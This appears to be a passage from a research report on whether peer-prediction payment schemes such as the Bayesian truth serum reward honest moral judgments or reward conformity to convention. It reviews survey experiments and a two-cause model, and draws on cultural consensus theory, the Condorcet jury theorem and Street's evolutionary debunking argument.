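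She can also calculate the prior that each community's forecasts imply. Let *a* be the average forecast of "yes" among members who said yes, and *b* the average forecast of "yes" among members who said no. Before a person knows her own answer, the share of yes answers she expects, *q*, should be the average of the forecasts she would make after each answer, weighted by how likely she is to give it. So q = q·a + (1 − q)·b, which gives

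q = b / (1 − a + b)

In the example about eating meat, *a* is 50% and *b* is 33%, so *q* is 40%. This is correct because Ana initially thought 20% and 60% were equally likely, and their average is 40%. The assumption passes the check if *q* is about the same in every community.

Lehmann says the truth serum has the advantage of making such a check easy, but in 2025 he knew of no study that had reported one. He adds that respondents in public datasets from related research have very different priors.

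Rival moral communities are likely to fail. Suppose half the respondents to a question about assisted dying live in religious towns and half in secular cities, and each community thinks the other is small. The average forecasts of "wrong" are

| | People who say "wrong" | People who say "not wrong" | Implied prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 65% | 60% | 63% |
| Cities | 25% | 20% | 21% |

A designer who ignored the communities could easily conclude that people's own answers raise their forecasts much more than they do. If 80% of townspeople and 20% of city people say "wrong", people who say "wrong" forecast on average that 57% of respondents will say it, and the others forecast 28%. Only 5 points of that 29-point gap remain within each community, and the rest comes from where people live.

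This kind of disagreement can make a lie score higher than an honest answer. Suppose Ana lives in one of the towns but thinks assisted dying is not wrong. She expects 60% of all respondents to say "wrong", and she knows that townspeople will forecast about 65% and city people about 20%. The geometric mean of the forecasts will then be about 36% for "wrong" and 53% for "not wrong". If she is right about the 60%, "wrong" will score ln(0.60/0.36) = 0.51 and her honest answer will score ln(0.40/0.53) = −0.28.

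Sometimes each community thinks the other is large. People who call assisted dying wrong might expect only 30% to agree with them, while their opponents expect 60% to call it wrong. The gap is then −30 points, and the question also fails the test of whether people's own answers raise their forecasts.

People with the same moral view may also hold it for different reasons. One person may think it wrong to eat meat because animals suffer, and another because her religion forbids it. If few people in her country share her religion, she may expect much less agreement than the first person does. The designer can ask for reasons in a follow-up question and compare the forecasts of agreement from people who gave different reasons.

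If the assumption fails, the designer could switch to a scheme that doesn't need it. Lehmann describes one by Radanovic and Faltings, which penalizes inconsistency between a respondent's answer and her forecast. He warns that such improvements usually make a scheme more complicated.

### Whether honesty pays and respondents believe it

Respondents in truth serum experiments usually don't see the scoring formula. Researchers tell them that an algorithm will score their honesty and that the highest scorers will get a bonus. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and points out that it works equally well whether or not the researchers calculate any scores, because it relies on respondents trusting the claim. The designer therefore has to check both whether the claim is true and whether respondents act on it.

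She can check the claim with her pilot data. For each yes/no question, she subtracts the information score of the answer each person rejected from the score of the answer they gave, then averages the differences. In the earlier example in which 40% said yes, "yes" scored 0.51 and "no" scored −0.20. The 40% scored 0.71 more than they would have by switching, and the 60% scored 0.71 less, so answering honestly lowered the average score by 0.14. A single question can have a negative average by chance, but the average over a large batch should be positive. That requires the more popular answer to usually be the one that people underestimate. Lehmann cites a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues in which honest answers did not maximize respondents' expected rewards.

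Explaining the payments instead is also risky. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, players of a simple peer prediction game could see exactly what each combination of reports would pay. Over repeated rounds, they quickly coordinated on false reports that paid more, and they were less truthful than players paid a flat fee. Coordination was unusually easy in this game because there were only two possible reports and people played it many times.

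The best evidence that respondents act on the claim comes from questions for which researchers know the truth or can estimate it. Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls and paid extra for heads and high numbers. The researchers couldn't see individual flips, but they knew how often heads should come up, so they could estimate how much people exaggerated. The truth serum instructions reduced the exaggeration. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones, and people who had read the instructions claimed to recognize fewer of the invented names. One of their experiments provides rare evidence for the scoring itself. The researchers promised respondents nothing about honesty and only showed them their scores after each question, but respondents still became more accurate as they went along.

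Lehmann describes two experiments on generosity, which is closer to morality. Weaver and Prelec found that people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the truth serum instructions, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Barrage and Lee (2010) had students vote on whether to donate to a public good. About 40% voted to donate when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical, and the instructions lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. A simple warning about the bias worked equally well, and the instructions affected only women and inexperienced respondents.

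In these experiments people had a reason to exaggerate, and the researchers knew which direction of change would make the answers more honest. But they asked people to report events and predict conduct, not to judge what is right. A person who says she would give 77% may also sincerely overestimate her generosity, in which case the instructions made her more careful rather than more honest.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the method for opinions about ethics. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), an experiment on what people consider fair in algorithms, paid a $5 "honesty bonus" to the top 10% of scorers on its most subjective multiple-choice questions. It relied on earlier validations and did not test whether the bonus made anyone more honest.

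### Experiments on moral and philosophical questions

In *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, Schoenegger (2021) tested the truth serum instructions on seven questions from published studies in experimental philosophy, which surveys people about philosophical cases. He analysed answers from 402 people on the recruitment platform Prolific. The 191 in the control group received a flat payment. The other 211 read the instructions, predicted how respondents would answer each question, and competed for a £1 bonus that went to the top third.

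Participants rated whether it is permissible to torture a terrorist who knows how to defuse a bomb that may kill thousands, which is plainly a moral question. Another question was whether a woman is responsible for ramming her neighbour's car when a brain tumour had left her unable to control her rage. A third was whether a skilled rollerblader shows the virtue of modesty if she sincerely believes she isn't very good. The rest concerned know-how, whether a government message restricts freedom of choice, the nature of truth, and determinism.

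Schoenegger found significant differences between the groups on these last four questions but not on torture, responsibility or modesty. In the control group, 68% agreed at least somewhat that the torture was permissible, compared with 70% in the truth serum group. His main test treated the control group's answers as an exact benchmark, though they were also only a sample. Only the differences on know-how and the nature of truth remained significant on a test that allows for chance variation in both groups.

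The largest change, on the know-how question, doesn't look much like an increase in honesty. The question was about a man who learns to change a lightbulb from the only accurate manual in a library full of fakes. The share of respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed that he knows how to change one rose from 5% to 27%. They might have been honestly uncertain, or making forecasts might have changed how they thought about the case, since only the truth serum group had to make forecasts while answering. Schoenegger says his experiment can't show which answers are more honest, and that it tests the instructions rather than the scoring.

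Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), repeated the experiment as a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan before data collection. They randomly divided 706 people in the UK into four groups:

- 178 received only a flat payment;
- 185 could also win a £1 bonus for "quality" answers;
- 173 forecast others' answers alongside their own, with no bonus;
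- 170 received the full truth serum treatment.

The first two groups also made forecasts, but only after answering all the questions.

The truth serum group and the flat-payment group did not differ significantly on any of the seven questions. Schoenegger and Verheyen measured differences with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two groups' answers are distributed identically. By convention, a V of 0.1 is small. The average was 0.087, with 0.074 for torture and 0.067 for responsibility. Because V can't be negative, chance alone would make it roughly 0.1 on average in groups of this size, so these figures give no sign of an effect. The modesty question, at 0.132, came closest to significance and just missed the strict threshold.

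They also found weak signs that forecasting changes people's answers. The group that made forecasts without a bonus differed from the flat-payment group on one question, about the nature of truth. This comparison was not in the approved plan, and no two groups differed significantly on a test that allows for chance variation in both. A cautious designer could still collect all the answers before asking for any forecasts.

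The experiment was designed to detect differences of about 0.1 or more, so it can't exclude smaller ones. Respondents may also have been honest already, since they had little reason to lie in an anonymous survey about an imaginary terrorist. The experiment can't distinguish that possibility from the instructions not working.

Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, chose questions that people might have a reason to answer dishonestly. Their registered report included 877 people from six English-speaking countries, who rated ten statements about social hierarchy, men and older people. After each question, everyone forecast others' answers. A control group of 295 received only the base payment. Another 289 read the truth serum instructions and could win a 50p bonus for each half of the survey by scoring in the top 50%. The remaining 293 had the same instructions and bonuses but were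 paid any bonus for the first half before starting the second, which Neville and Williams hoped would increase participants' trust.

The two truth serum groups agreed less with the socially undesirable statements than the control group did, although Neville and Williams had predicted that more honest respondents would agree more. On a scale from 10 to 50, the control group averaged 25.0, the truth serum group without the early payment 23.1, and the one with it 22.9. Together, the truth serum groups were 0.36 standard deviations below the control group (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.49). The early payment made no detectable difference.

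Four statements showed significant changes individually. People in the truth serum groups agreed less that men have worse chances in the job market than women, that younger people are usually more productive at work, and that doctors spend too much time treating sickly older people. The fourth change, on whether men face discrimination, went in the predicted direction. Of the four statements, only the one about doctors is a moral judgment.

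The results for moral judgments in the three experiments were as follows.

| Moral judgment | Effect of the truth serum instructions |
|---|---|
| Torturing the terrorist is permissible | None detected by Schoenegger or by Schoenegger and Verheyen |
| The woman with the tumour is responsible | None detected by either |
| The rollerblader is being modest | Borderline in both, but not significant |
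| Four statements defending inequality between groups | None detected by Neville and Williams |
| Doctors spend too much time on sickly older people | Less agreement |
| Older people don't need the best seats on buses | None detected |

Neville and Williams offer two explanations for the overall fall in agreement. Respondents may have tried harder to look good because they knew somebody would scrutinize their answers, in which case the instructions made them less honest. Or the researchers may have misjudged which answers were socially desirable. In a young and well-educated sample, agreeing that younger people are more productive may be the conventional answer, so that disagreeing takes more thought or honesty. The data fit both explanations, but the treatment worked only if the second is right.

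The survey didn't establish whether respondents believed honesty would pay. Neville and Williams asked what percentage of participants would get a bonus, and 96% of the truth serum group and 76% of the group with the early payment answered correctly. But a person can remember the percentage and still think the money will go to people with respectable opinions. A better question would be whether an honest but unpopular answer would earn more than a dishonest popular one.

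A designer can also include some questions whose true answers she knows, as Weaver and Prelec did with their invented names. She might ask respondents which charities they have heard of and include some invented ones in the list. If the instructions make respondents less likely to claim that they know the invented charities, they probably believe that honest answers earn more. They may still hide an unpopular moral view, because defending torture would draw much more disapproval than admitting that they have never heard of a charity.

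## Finding which shared cause the payment rewards

A pilot survey can establish that people's moral answers correlate, but not why. For example, almost everyone would say that it is wrong to torture a cat for fun. It may be wrong and they can all tell, or their parents may have taught them so, or they may know it is the respectable thing to say, or humans may have evolved to recoil from cruelty. Any of these would make one person's answer a good guide to another's, which is all that peer prediction requires.

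The schemes calculate payments only from people's answers and, sometimes, their forecasts of other people's answers. Suppose Ana and Ben give the same answer to 58% of a large batch of yes/no questions, and each says yes half the time. Then both say yes to 29% of the questions, both say no to 29%, and they disagree about the remaining 42%. One explanation is that each recognizes the right answer 70% of the time and they err independently, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Another is that each recognizes the local custom 70% of the time, again with independent errors, and the custom has nothing to do with right and wrong. Both explanations would produce the same percentages, so any scheme must pay the same under both. Asking for forecasts doesn't help, because Ana would base her forecast of Ben's answer on the same probabilities either way.

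In *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, Kamble, Shah and colleagues (2015) let the hidden state include everything about an object that could affect how people evaluate it, measurable or not. For a student's solution to a mathematical problem, they mention elegance, handwriting and clarity. For the question of whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, the hidden state would include whether the lie is wrong, what the medical profession teaches, what the churches teach, and how harsh the word "lie" sounds. Dasgupta and Ghosh's model has only one hidden variable, the correct answer, but they assume this rather than infer it from the answers.

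### A model with two causes

A simple model, invented for this report as an illustration, lets us calculate what happens when two causes compete.

Each yes/no moral question has a right answer, T, and a conventional answer, C, which is what respectable people in the respondents' society say. Both are equally likely to be yes or no. The model leaves open what makes T right. Everyone has two signals about each question:

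- her conscience, which matches T 70% of the time and so has a strength of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4;
- her knowledge of convention, which matches C 95% of the time and so has a strength of 0.9.

The two strengths differ because most people know what they are supposed to say much more reliably than they know what is right. People's errors are independent of one another.

Convention may or may not be a good guide to what is right. Let

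r = 2 · P(C = T) − 1

so that r is 0 if convention is right half the time, 1 if it is always right, and negative if it is usually wrong.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, which pays for agreement beyond chance across many questions, two people who report the same kind of signal earn on average

s_Ana · s_Ben / 2

If one of them reports her conscience and the other reports convention, they earn r times that amount. A convention report has a strength of 0.9 as a report about C, but only 0.9 × r as a report about T. The average payments are

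| What Ana and Ben report | Convention is right 50% of the time (r = 0) | Convention is right 75% of the time (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both report conscience | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One reports conscience, the other convention | 0 | 0.09 |
| Both report convention | 0.405 | 0.405 |

When r is 0, everyone reporting conscience is an equilibrium, and so is everyone reporting convention, because a respondent who switches alone earns nothing. But convention pays about five times as much. If a share q of Ana's possible peers report convention and the rest report conscience, she can expect 0.405 × q for reporting convention and 0.08 × (1 − q) for reporting conscience. Convention pays better once q passes 16.5%, or about one peer in six.

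When r is 0.5, reporting conscience is no longer an equilibrium. Even if everyone else reports their conscience, Ana earns 0.09 by reporting convention and 0.08 by reporting her own conscience. With these strengths, that happens whenever convention is right more than about 72% of the time.

Ana can switch to the conventional answer without being dishonest. When convention is right 75% of the time, following it as she understands it makes her right 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5% of the time, while following her conscience makes her right 70% of the time. If the two conflict, convention is more likely to be right. So if the designer asks "Is this more likely than not to be wrong?", Ana's truthful answer is the conventional one. To get a report of her conscience, the designer would have to ask something like "Does this strike you as wrong?" and pay in a way that doesn't penalize her for answering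 truthfully.

Following convention makes each respondent slightly more accurate, but it makes the designer's majority vote much less accurate. If 101 people report their consciences, the majority will be wrong on only about one question in 77,000. If they report convention, the majority will almost always give C, which is wrong on one question in four, and recruiting more people won't change that. A majority vote of three conscience reports is right 78% of the time, which is better than a majority vote of any number of convention reports.

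The figure for 101 people depends heavily on their consciences erring independently. If a common upbringing distorted all their consciences in the same way, that upbringing would be a third shared cause, and adding respondents would not remove the distortion.

### Signals that are cheap and widely shared

The model is a moral version of a problem in Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), where students grade one another's essays. A student has to read an essay carefully to judge its quality, but she can see its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. Gao and colleagues therefore give each student two signals. One is informative about quality and takes effort to get. The other takes no effort, and in the simplest version it is unrelated to quality and the same for every student. They say their results extend to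 effortless signals that are partly informative and only partly shared.

They prove that no scheme can guarantee that honest, careful grading is the best-paid equilibrium if it sees only reports and the designer doesn't know how the signals are distributed. The proof swaps two signals. Suppose the scheme can elicit two signals, one of which pays every student at least as much as the other. The designer can't tell from the reports which of the two she wanted, so there is a possible classroom in which the better-paid signal is the useless one. If the students there all report the useless signal, they earn at least as much as they would by all grading honestly and carefully, and they avoid the effort of reading, so everyone is better off.

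Gao and colleagues leave out Prelec's truth serum because its guarantee requires infinitely many respondents, but the truth serum has a similar weakness. Under Prelec's formula, the scores of all respondents add up to zero whatever they report. Respondents therefore earn no more on average when they all consult their consciences than when they all report the conventional view, even though consulting their consciences takes more effort.

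The theorem shows only that bad settings exist, and a designer has to judge whether her questions create one. Questions about lying, theft and adultery probably do, since nearly everyone knows the conventional answers without thinking. An unfamiliar case with no conventional answer gives respondents less to coordinate on, but they may still look for an easy cue, such as whether the wording makes the person in the story sound sympathetic.

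Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks. A teaching assistant grades a random sample of the essays, and students earn more on those essays if their grades agree with hers. Gao and colleagues find that the designer should then drop peer prediction, because a flat payment for unchecked essays keeps students honest with no more checks than peer prediction needs, and often fewer. The flat payment also makes honesty the best policy for each student whatever the others do.

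Spot checks identify the cause, because the teaching assistant's grades come from reading the essays. To use spot checks for moral questions, the designer would need people whose moral judgments she already has reason to trust. She would also need a way to know that their judgments were not just a more educated version of convention.

Even having infallible moral judges check the answers might not be enough to make conscience reports pay best. In the two-cause model with r = 0.5, if the designer checks every answer against T itself and again pays for agreement beyond chance, a convention report earns 0.225 on average and a conscience report earns 0.20. Gao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the signal the designer wants earns enough more under spot checks to cover the extra effort it takes. They point out that if the low-effort signal were a perfect guide to quality, the designer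 would not want the higher-effort one. But here convention is only slightly more accurate for each person, and the designer still wants conscience reports because they become far more accurate when she combines them.

### Paying for what the cheap signal leaves out

Maine is the US state closest to Africa, but most people who are asked will say Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) use this example in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, where they want to pay experts for saying Maine without having to know the answer themselves. They rely on the fact that someone who has looked up the answer also knows that most people will say Florida, whereas someone who guesses Florida doesn't know that experts say Maine. Their key assumption is that people who have more expertise, or make more effort, know what people with less believe.

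One peer prediction mechanism asks each respondent for her own answer and, optionally, for the answers that less careful people would give. It pays for each level of information separately, and only for what that level adds to the ones below it.

In the paper's main example, graders can assess an essay's length, writing and quality. Quality and writing match in 80% of essays, and graders judge writing much more reliably than quality. A grader who checks only length and writing has almost 99% as much information about the other graders' signals as one who also assesses quality, so an ordinary scheme would pay her almost as much. But once the designer sets aside what length and writing predict, the grader who assesses quality has 2.8 times as much information about the others' quality signals as the one who doesn't. Both amounts of information are tiny, so the designer has to pay a very high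 rate for them. At the cheapest rates that work in the example, the designer pays more than 700 times as much per unit of information for quality as for writing.

In the version for small batches, the designer groups essays that match on signals that take little effort to observe, such as having no typos, and pays only for agreement beyond chance within each group. A grader who gives every essay without typos a high mark then earns nothing, like a diner who always says "good".

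This works well in the two-cause model. The designer asks each respondent for both the conventional answer and their own judgment. On questions where a respondent and a peer give the same conventional answer, she pays for agreement between their own judgments. With r = 0.5, Ana earns 0.064 on average if she reports her conscience and 0.017 if she reports convention as her own judgment. She therefore does better to report her conscience, even though convention is the better guide to what is right.

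The method removes only those shared causes that the designer has thought of and can measure. Suppose half the respondents took the same ethics course and became utilitarians. They know what ordinary people think, and they agree with one another on questions where ordinary people don't. The scheme would pay them well for that agreement whether or not utilitarianism is true.

Kong and Schoenebeck also give an algorithm that infers levels of expertise from the data when the designer doesn't know them. It sorts respondents' lists of answers into clusters, and ranks one cluster above another if someone whose own answers are in the first also supplied answers that belong to the second. This is a sensible way to find experts on trivia and essays, but on moral questions it may often pick out minorities instead. Vegans can easily say what meat-eaters think about meat, but many meat-eaters would struggle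 to say what vegans think about honey, so the algorithm would rank vegans higher. People who live among a majority learn its opinions, so the algorithm would also rank members of a small cult above their neighbours.

They suggest a simpler version in which some graders have only 15 seconds per essay and the designer pays the others for what they add to these hasty judgments. A designer could do this with moral questions too, but she would be paying for whatever people come to share by thinking longer, which might be a grasp of the reasons or a standard rationalization. They also propose treating stereotypes about race and sex like the hasty judgments, so that nobody earns extra for sharing them. A designer who suspects that moral answers mostly reflect religion or party could likewise pay only for agreement that these don't predict. But if religious people were right about something because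 of what their religion had taught them, she wouldn't pay for that either.

Kong and Schoenebeck did not test any of this on real respondents, and their analysis of the algorithm assumes an unlimited number of questions. They also acknowledge that their key assumption fails if people with less expertise coordinate on something an expert would not think to look at, such as the third letter of the third word.

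### Recovering a culture's answer key

Anthropologists have long used the correlations between people's answers to find out what a culture believes. An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious doesn't know the culture's answers or which villagers to rely on. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both at once, using a method that became known as cultural consensus theory.

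They define an informant's competence, D, as the probability that she knows the culture's answer to a question. If she doesn't know, she guesses. On a yes/no question she is therefore right with probability (1 + D)/2, which makes her competence the same number as the strength of her signal. Two informants agree with probability

(1 + D_i · D_j) / 2

Doubling two people's rate of agreement and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of their competences. When yes and no are equally common, Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme for rewarding good answers pays half of that product, so it pays people for what anthropologists would call knowing their culture.

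With three informants, the anthropologist can work out each one's competence. If the products are 0.72 for Ana and Ben, 0.54 for Ana and Carla, and 0.48 for Ben and Carla, then the square of Ana's competence is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, and her competence is 0.9. With more informants, the anthropologist looks for the competences that best fit all the pairs. She then infers the answers by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to more competent informants.

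The method assumes that a single answer key applies to everybody, that informants answer independently once the key is fixed, and that each informant's competence is the same on every question. The first two assumptions are the shared state and conditional independence, stated in anthropologists' terms.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true/false questions of general knowledge. Their estimates of the students' competence, made without the answer key, had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The method also recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It failed on the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most of the students wrongly believed.

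Anthropologists usually want to know a culture's answers, even when those answers are factually wrong. In data from Guatemala, 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and their average competence was 0.82. Seventeen of them said that polio was not contagious. That answer is medically wrong, but an anthropologist can use it as evidence of what people there believe.

Moral judgments raise the same choice. Romney and colleagues mention a study that predicted whether families used corporal punishment from how closely their members agreed with the consensus on appropriate ways to discipline children. If a society approved of beating children, someone who thought it was wrong would count as less competent. That would reasonably describe her knowledge of local norms, but a designer who used it to measure her moral judgment would be assuming that those norms were correct.

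Suppose that, in the two-cause model, r is 0.5 and nearly everyone reports convention, while Ana alone reports her conscience. She matches the conventional answer 60% of the time, so the method estimates her competence at 0.2 and everyone else's at 0.9. It can't distinguish her from someone who has barely learned what her society expects.

Romney and colleagues offer a test of whether a single answer key exists. The anthropologist runs a factor analysis on how much each pair of informants agrees. The first factor should account for several times as much of the variance as the second, and every informant should have a positive value on it. The data on contagion passed easily, with 69% of the variance on the first factor and 8% on the second. When people in the same study said whether each disease needed a hot or a cold remedy, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and many informants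 had negative values on the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants shared no coherent beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

The same test would be worth running on moral answers, since a failure would be a sign that they have more than one shared cause, or none. But passing wouldn't show whether a crowd reports conscience or convention, because either crowd has a single answer key and its ideal data would pass. In practice, convention data would probably pass more easily. Romney and colleagues say the model's assumptions probably don't hold if the average correlation between informants is much below 0.3. In the two-cause model, the correlation is 0.81 between convention reporters and 0.16 between conscience reporters, so a designer who followed this guideline would keep the convention data and discard the conscience data.

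Many researchers who build moral tests for language models don't run such a check. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticizes Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories, NormAd and several similar collections for treating majority votes as the correct answers. The Social Chemistry 101 team collected explanations that reveal quite different reasoning, but still trained models on the most common answers.

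A designer who only wants to know which respondents are most competent may do better to estimate competence directly than to infer it from their payments. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) tested whether payments measure the quality of students' grading, using simulated classes and four semesters of real data. The standard schemes largely failed, and the ones that measured quality best were also the easiest for students to exploit. Combining the schemes with statistical models of how graders behave made some of them both more accurate and harder to exploit. These models can reduce the noise in a score, but they would work just as well for a respondent who was reporting convention.

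If a sample contains more than one consensus, the designer can allow for more than one answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of cultural consensus theory that does this. Suppose half the respondents report conscience, half report convention, and r is 0. People in each group agree with one another more than chance would predict, but not with people in the other group, so with enough questions a model of this kind could separate the groups and produce an answer key for each. The designer would still have to decide for herself which key was moral. She couldn't just choose the group whose members agree more, because in this case that group is the one reporting convention.

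## What is rewarded if moral facts are independent of opinion

If moral realism is true, the right answer T in the two-cause model is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and respondents may not be able to detect it. Peer prediction can reward Ana for getting T right only if her reference peers, the people whose answers determine her score, can detect T to some degree and report what they detect.

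### What an insightful respondent earns

Suppose Ana has unusual moral insight and is right about 90% of moral questions, which gives her a strength of 0.8. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, if yes and no are equally likely, she earns on average half the product of her strength and her peer's, so her payment also depends on how accurate her peer is.

| Ana's peers | Ana earns | Her peers earn from one another |
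|---|---|---|
| Report consciences that are right 70% of the time | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Report convention, which is right 75% of the time (r = 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.405 |
| Are right only 30% of the time | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The scheme works as the designer hopes when the peers report their consciences. Ana's signal is twice as strong as theirs, and she earns twice as much.

Among people who report convention, Ana earns 0.18 by saying what she thinks is right. She knows the convention as well as they do and would earn 0.405 by repeating it. The scheme pays them more than twice as much as her, even though she is right on 90% of questions and they are right on 72.5%. She also earns slightly more here than she did among the conscience reporters, so the designer can't tell from the size of her payment which group she is in.

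The last group might be free citizens of a slave society answering questions about what an owner may do to a slave. They are usually wrong, but they tend to give the same wrong answers, so they earn exactly as much from one another as the conscience reporters do. Ana loses 0.16 per question. She could instead gain 0.16 by always giving the opposite of the answer she believes. Her knowledge of what is right would make this profitable because it helps her predict her peers' wrong answers.

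The designer can't tell from the answers that this has happened. If Ana is right 90% of the time and her peers 30%, she agrees with a given peer on 34% of questions and the peers agree with one another on 58%. The percentages are the same if she is right 10% of the time and they are right 70%. The method that Romney and colleagues used on Guatemalan villagers could show that Ana's signal is twice as strong as her peers' and points the other way, but not whether Ana or her peers have the corrupt values. Reversing the sign of everybody's strength leaves every payment unchanged, so the scheme can't distinguish people who are reliably right from people who are reliably wrong.

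Real peers will be a mixture, some with positive strength and some with negative. Ana's average payment is 0.4 times the average strength of her peers' answers as reports about T. If 60% of her peers have a strength of 0.4 and the other 40% have a strength of −0.4, the average is 0.08 and she earns 0.032. She gains from reporting her insight if her peers are right more than half the time on average, and loses if they are right less than half.

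### Whether people do better than chance

Political philosophers have argued about the same condition because of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a group that votes sincerely on a yes/no question with a correct answer. If each member is more than 50% likely to be right and the votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. Later versions allow some correlation between votes and require only that the members' average chance of being right exceeds 50%.

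Schamberger (2021) reports in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* that if voters are each right 55% of the time, a majority of 100 voters is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 600 more than 99% of the time. The theorem also implies that if voters are right only 45% of the time, a majority of 600 will be wrong more than 99% of the time, and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

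Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann use the theorem to defend democracy in their book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018). They think the competence condition is easy to meet, and write in a passage Schamberger quotes that "it is hard to see how people, in general, would be worse than random." They argue that people who know nothing about a question will vote at random, and that anyone who takes an interest in it or happens to pick up relevant information should do slightly better.

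The philosopher David Estlund points out that systematic prejudices such as racism and sexism can make people less accurate than a coin flip. Unlike a coin's mistakes, a racist voter's mistakes on many questions all go in the same direction. Goodin and Spiekermann hope that giving everybody the vote brings in people with different biases. Schamberger replies that this helps only if the biases roughly cancel out, which somebody would have to check in each case. A designer who recruits a diverse sample of respondents relies on the same hope.

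Voters' competence is hard to measure directly, so Schamberger looks at what they decide. According to realism, moral facts don't change constantly or differ between countries. If legislators were better than chance and the theorem's other conditions held, legislatures with hundreds of members would nearly always be right, so they would nearly always agree. With 600 members who are each right 55% of the time, any two legislatures should agree on about 98% of questions. But some parliaments have legalized same-sex marriage, active euthanasia and certain drugs while others have refused, and majority opinion within a country keeps changing. He concludes that if realism is true, at least one of the theorem's conditions fails.

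He considers several objections to this conclusion. Democracies may disagree less than dictatorships do, but they still disagree far more than the theorem predicts. Another objection is that democracies are young and may still converge on the right answers. For example, the number of countries that allow same-sex marriage has been growing, and when he wrote, no parliament had reversed its own decision to legalize it. He replies that similar convergence is hard to find on economic and social policy, and that countries can converge on mistakes. Many Western states have restricted asylum in recent years, and he doubts that they were right to do so.

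Schamberger considers the strongest objection to be that the right policy depends on a country's circumstances. A utilitarian could think that a religious country should give its churches more money than a secular one should. But utilitarians who write about abortion or euthanasia rarely recommend opposite laws for different countries. Schamberger also imagines that members of the British parliament and the US Congress swap seats for some years, after getting to know each other's countries and settling there permanently with their families. He expects the British would raise American spending on health care and shorten prison sentences, and the Americans would move British policy in the opposite direction. If so, the countries' policies differ largely because of their legislators' values rather than their circumstances.

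A related suggestion is that wide public acceptance gives legislators a moral reason to pass a law. He accepts this but thinks the reason is too weak to make euthanasia right in one country and wrong in another. Finally, politicians may vote to keep their seats rather than for what they believe to be right, in which case the sincerity condition fails.

A designer's survey respondents are anonymous and have no parliamentary seats to keep, so votes in parliament are weaker evidence about them than about politicians. However, polls show that ordinary people's opinions also shift.

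The argument also doesn't show that competence is the condition that fails. Suppose that all the members of each parliament follow their national culture, and that each culture is right about 60% of questions, independently of the others. Then every legislator is better than chance, but a parliament is right only 60% of the time however many members it has, and two parliaments agree on only 52% of questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in fundamental tension, and this example shows one way that can happen. The legislators' votes are independent only if we hold their shared culture fixed, but if that culture is wrong about euthanasia, its members are unlikely to be right about it.

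A designer who recruited all her respondents from one such country would have much the same problem as with the people who report convention. These respondents would earn 0.5 from one another on average, and Ana would earn 0.08 from them. If the designer recruited peers from many countries, Ana would still earn 0.08 for her insight, but the others would earn less by repeating their own culture's answers. They would earn only 0.02 if all their peers came from other countries.

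Legislatures also vote mostly on questions that people disagree about, so their record may understate how competent people are in general. Most people are probably far better than chance at judging whether it is wrong to torture a cat for fun. But a scheme that works only on questions like that is of little use to a designer, since she could answer them herself.

She might judge respondents instead of answers, for example by how well informed or unprejudiced they are. *Does this democracy work*, a 2025 article on voting and the philosophy of science, argues that this is no easier, because to know that some quality helps voters find the truth about justice, we would need to be able to recognize that truth.

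### Evolution as a shared cause

Recruiting people from many countries can't remove a cause that affects everyone. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection is such a cause. Almost everywhere, people think that they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, that they should return favours, and that someone who deliberately harms others deserves to be shunned or punished. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of the same tendencies, such as helping those who have groomed them or shared food.

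Street argues that natural selection gave people basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, not finished moral judgments. These tendencies strongly influenced the judgments that people later formed through reflection and culture. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, for example, males might feel that circumstances often called for killing another male's offspring, and human morality would probably look very different. Street presents these claims as plausible speculation, and her argument depends on their being roughly correct.

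A realist then has to say how natural selection is related to the moral truth. One option is to say they are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat could reach Bermuda, but only by luck, and by the same reasoning most of our moral judgments would probably be mistaken.

Street agrees that reasoning has changed people's values a great deal, but she points out that when people use reasoning to correct their moral judgments, they always assess some of those judgments by relying on others. If evolution has distorted all of them, people are correcting distorted judgments with other distorted judgments.

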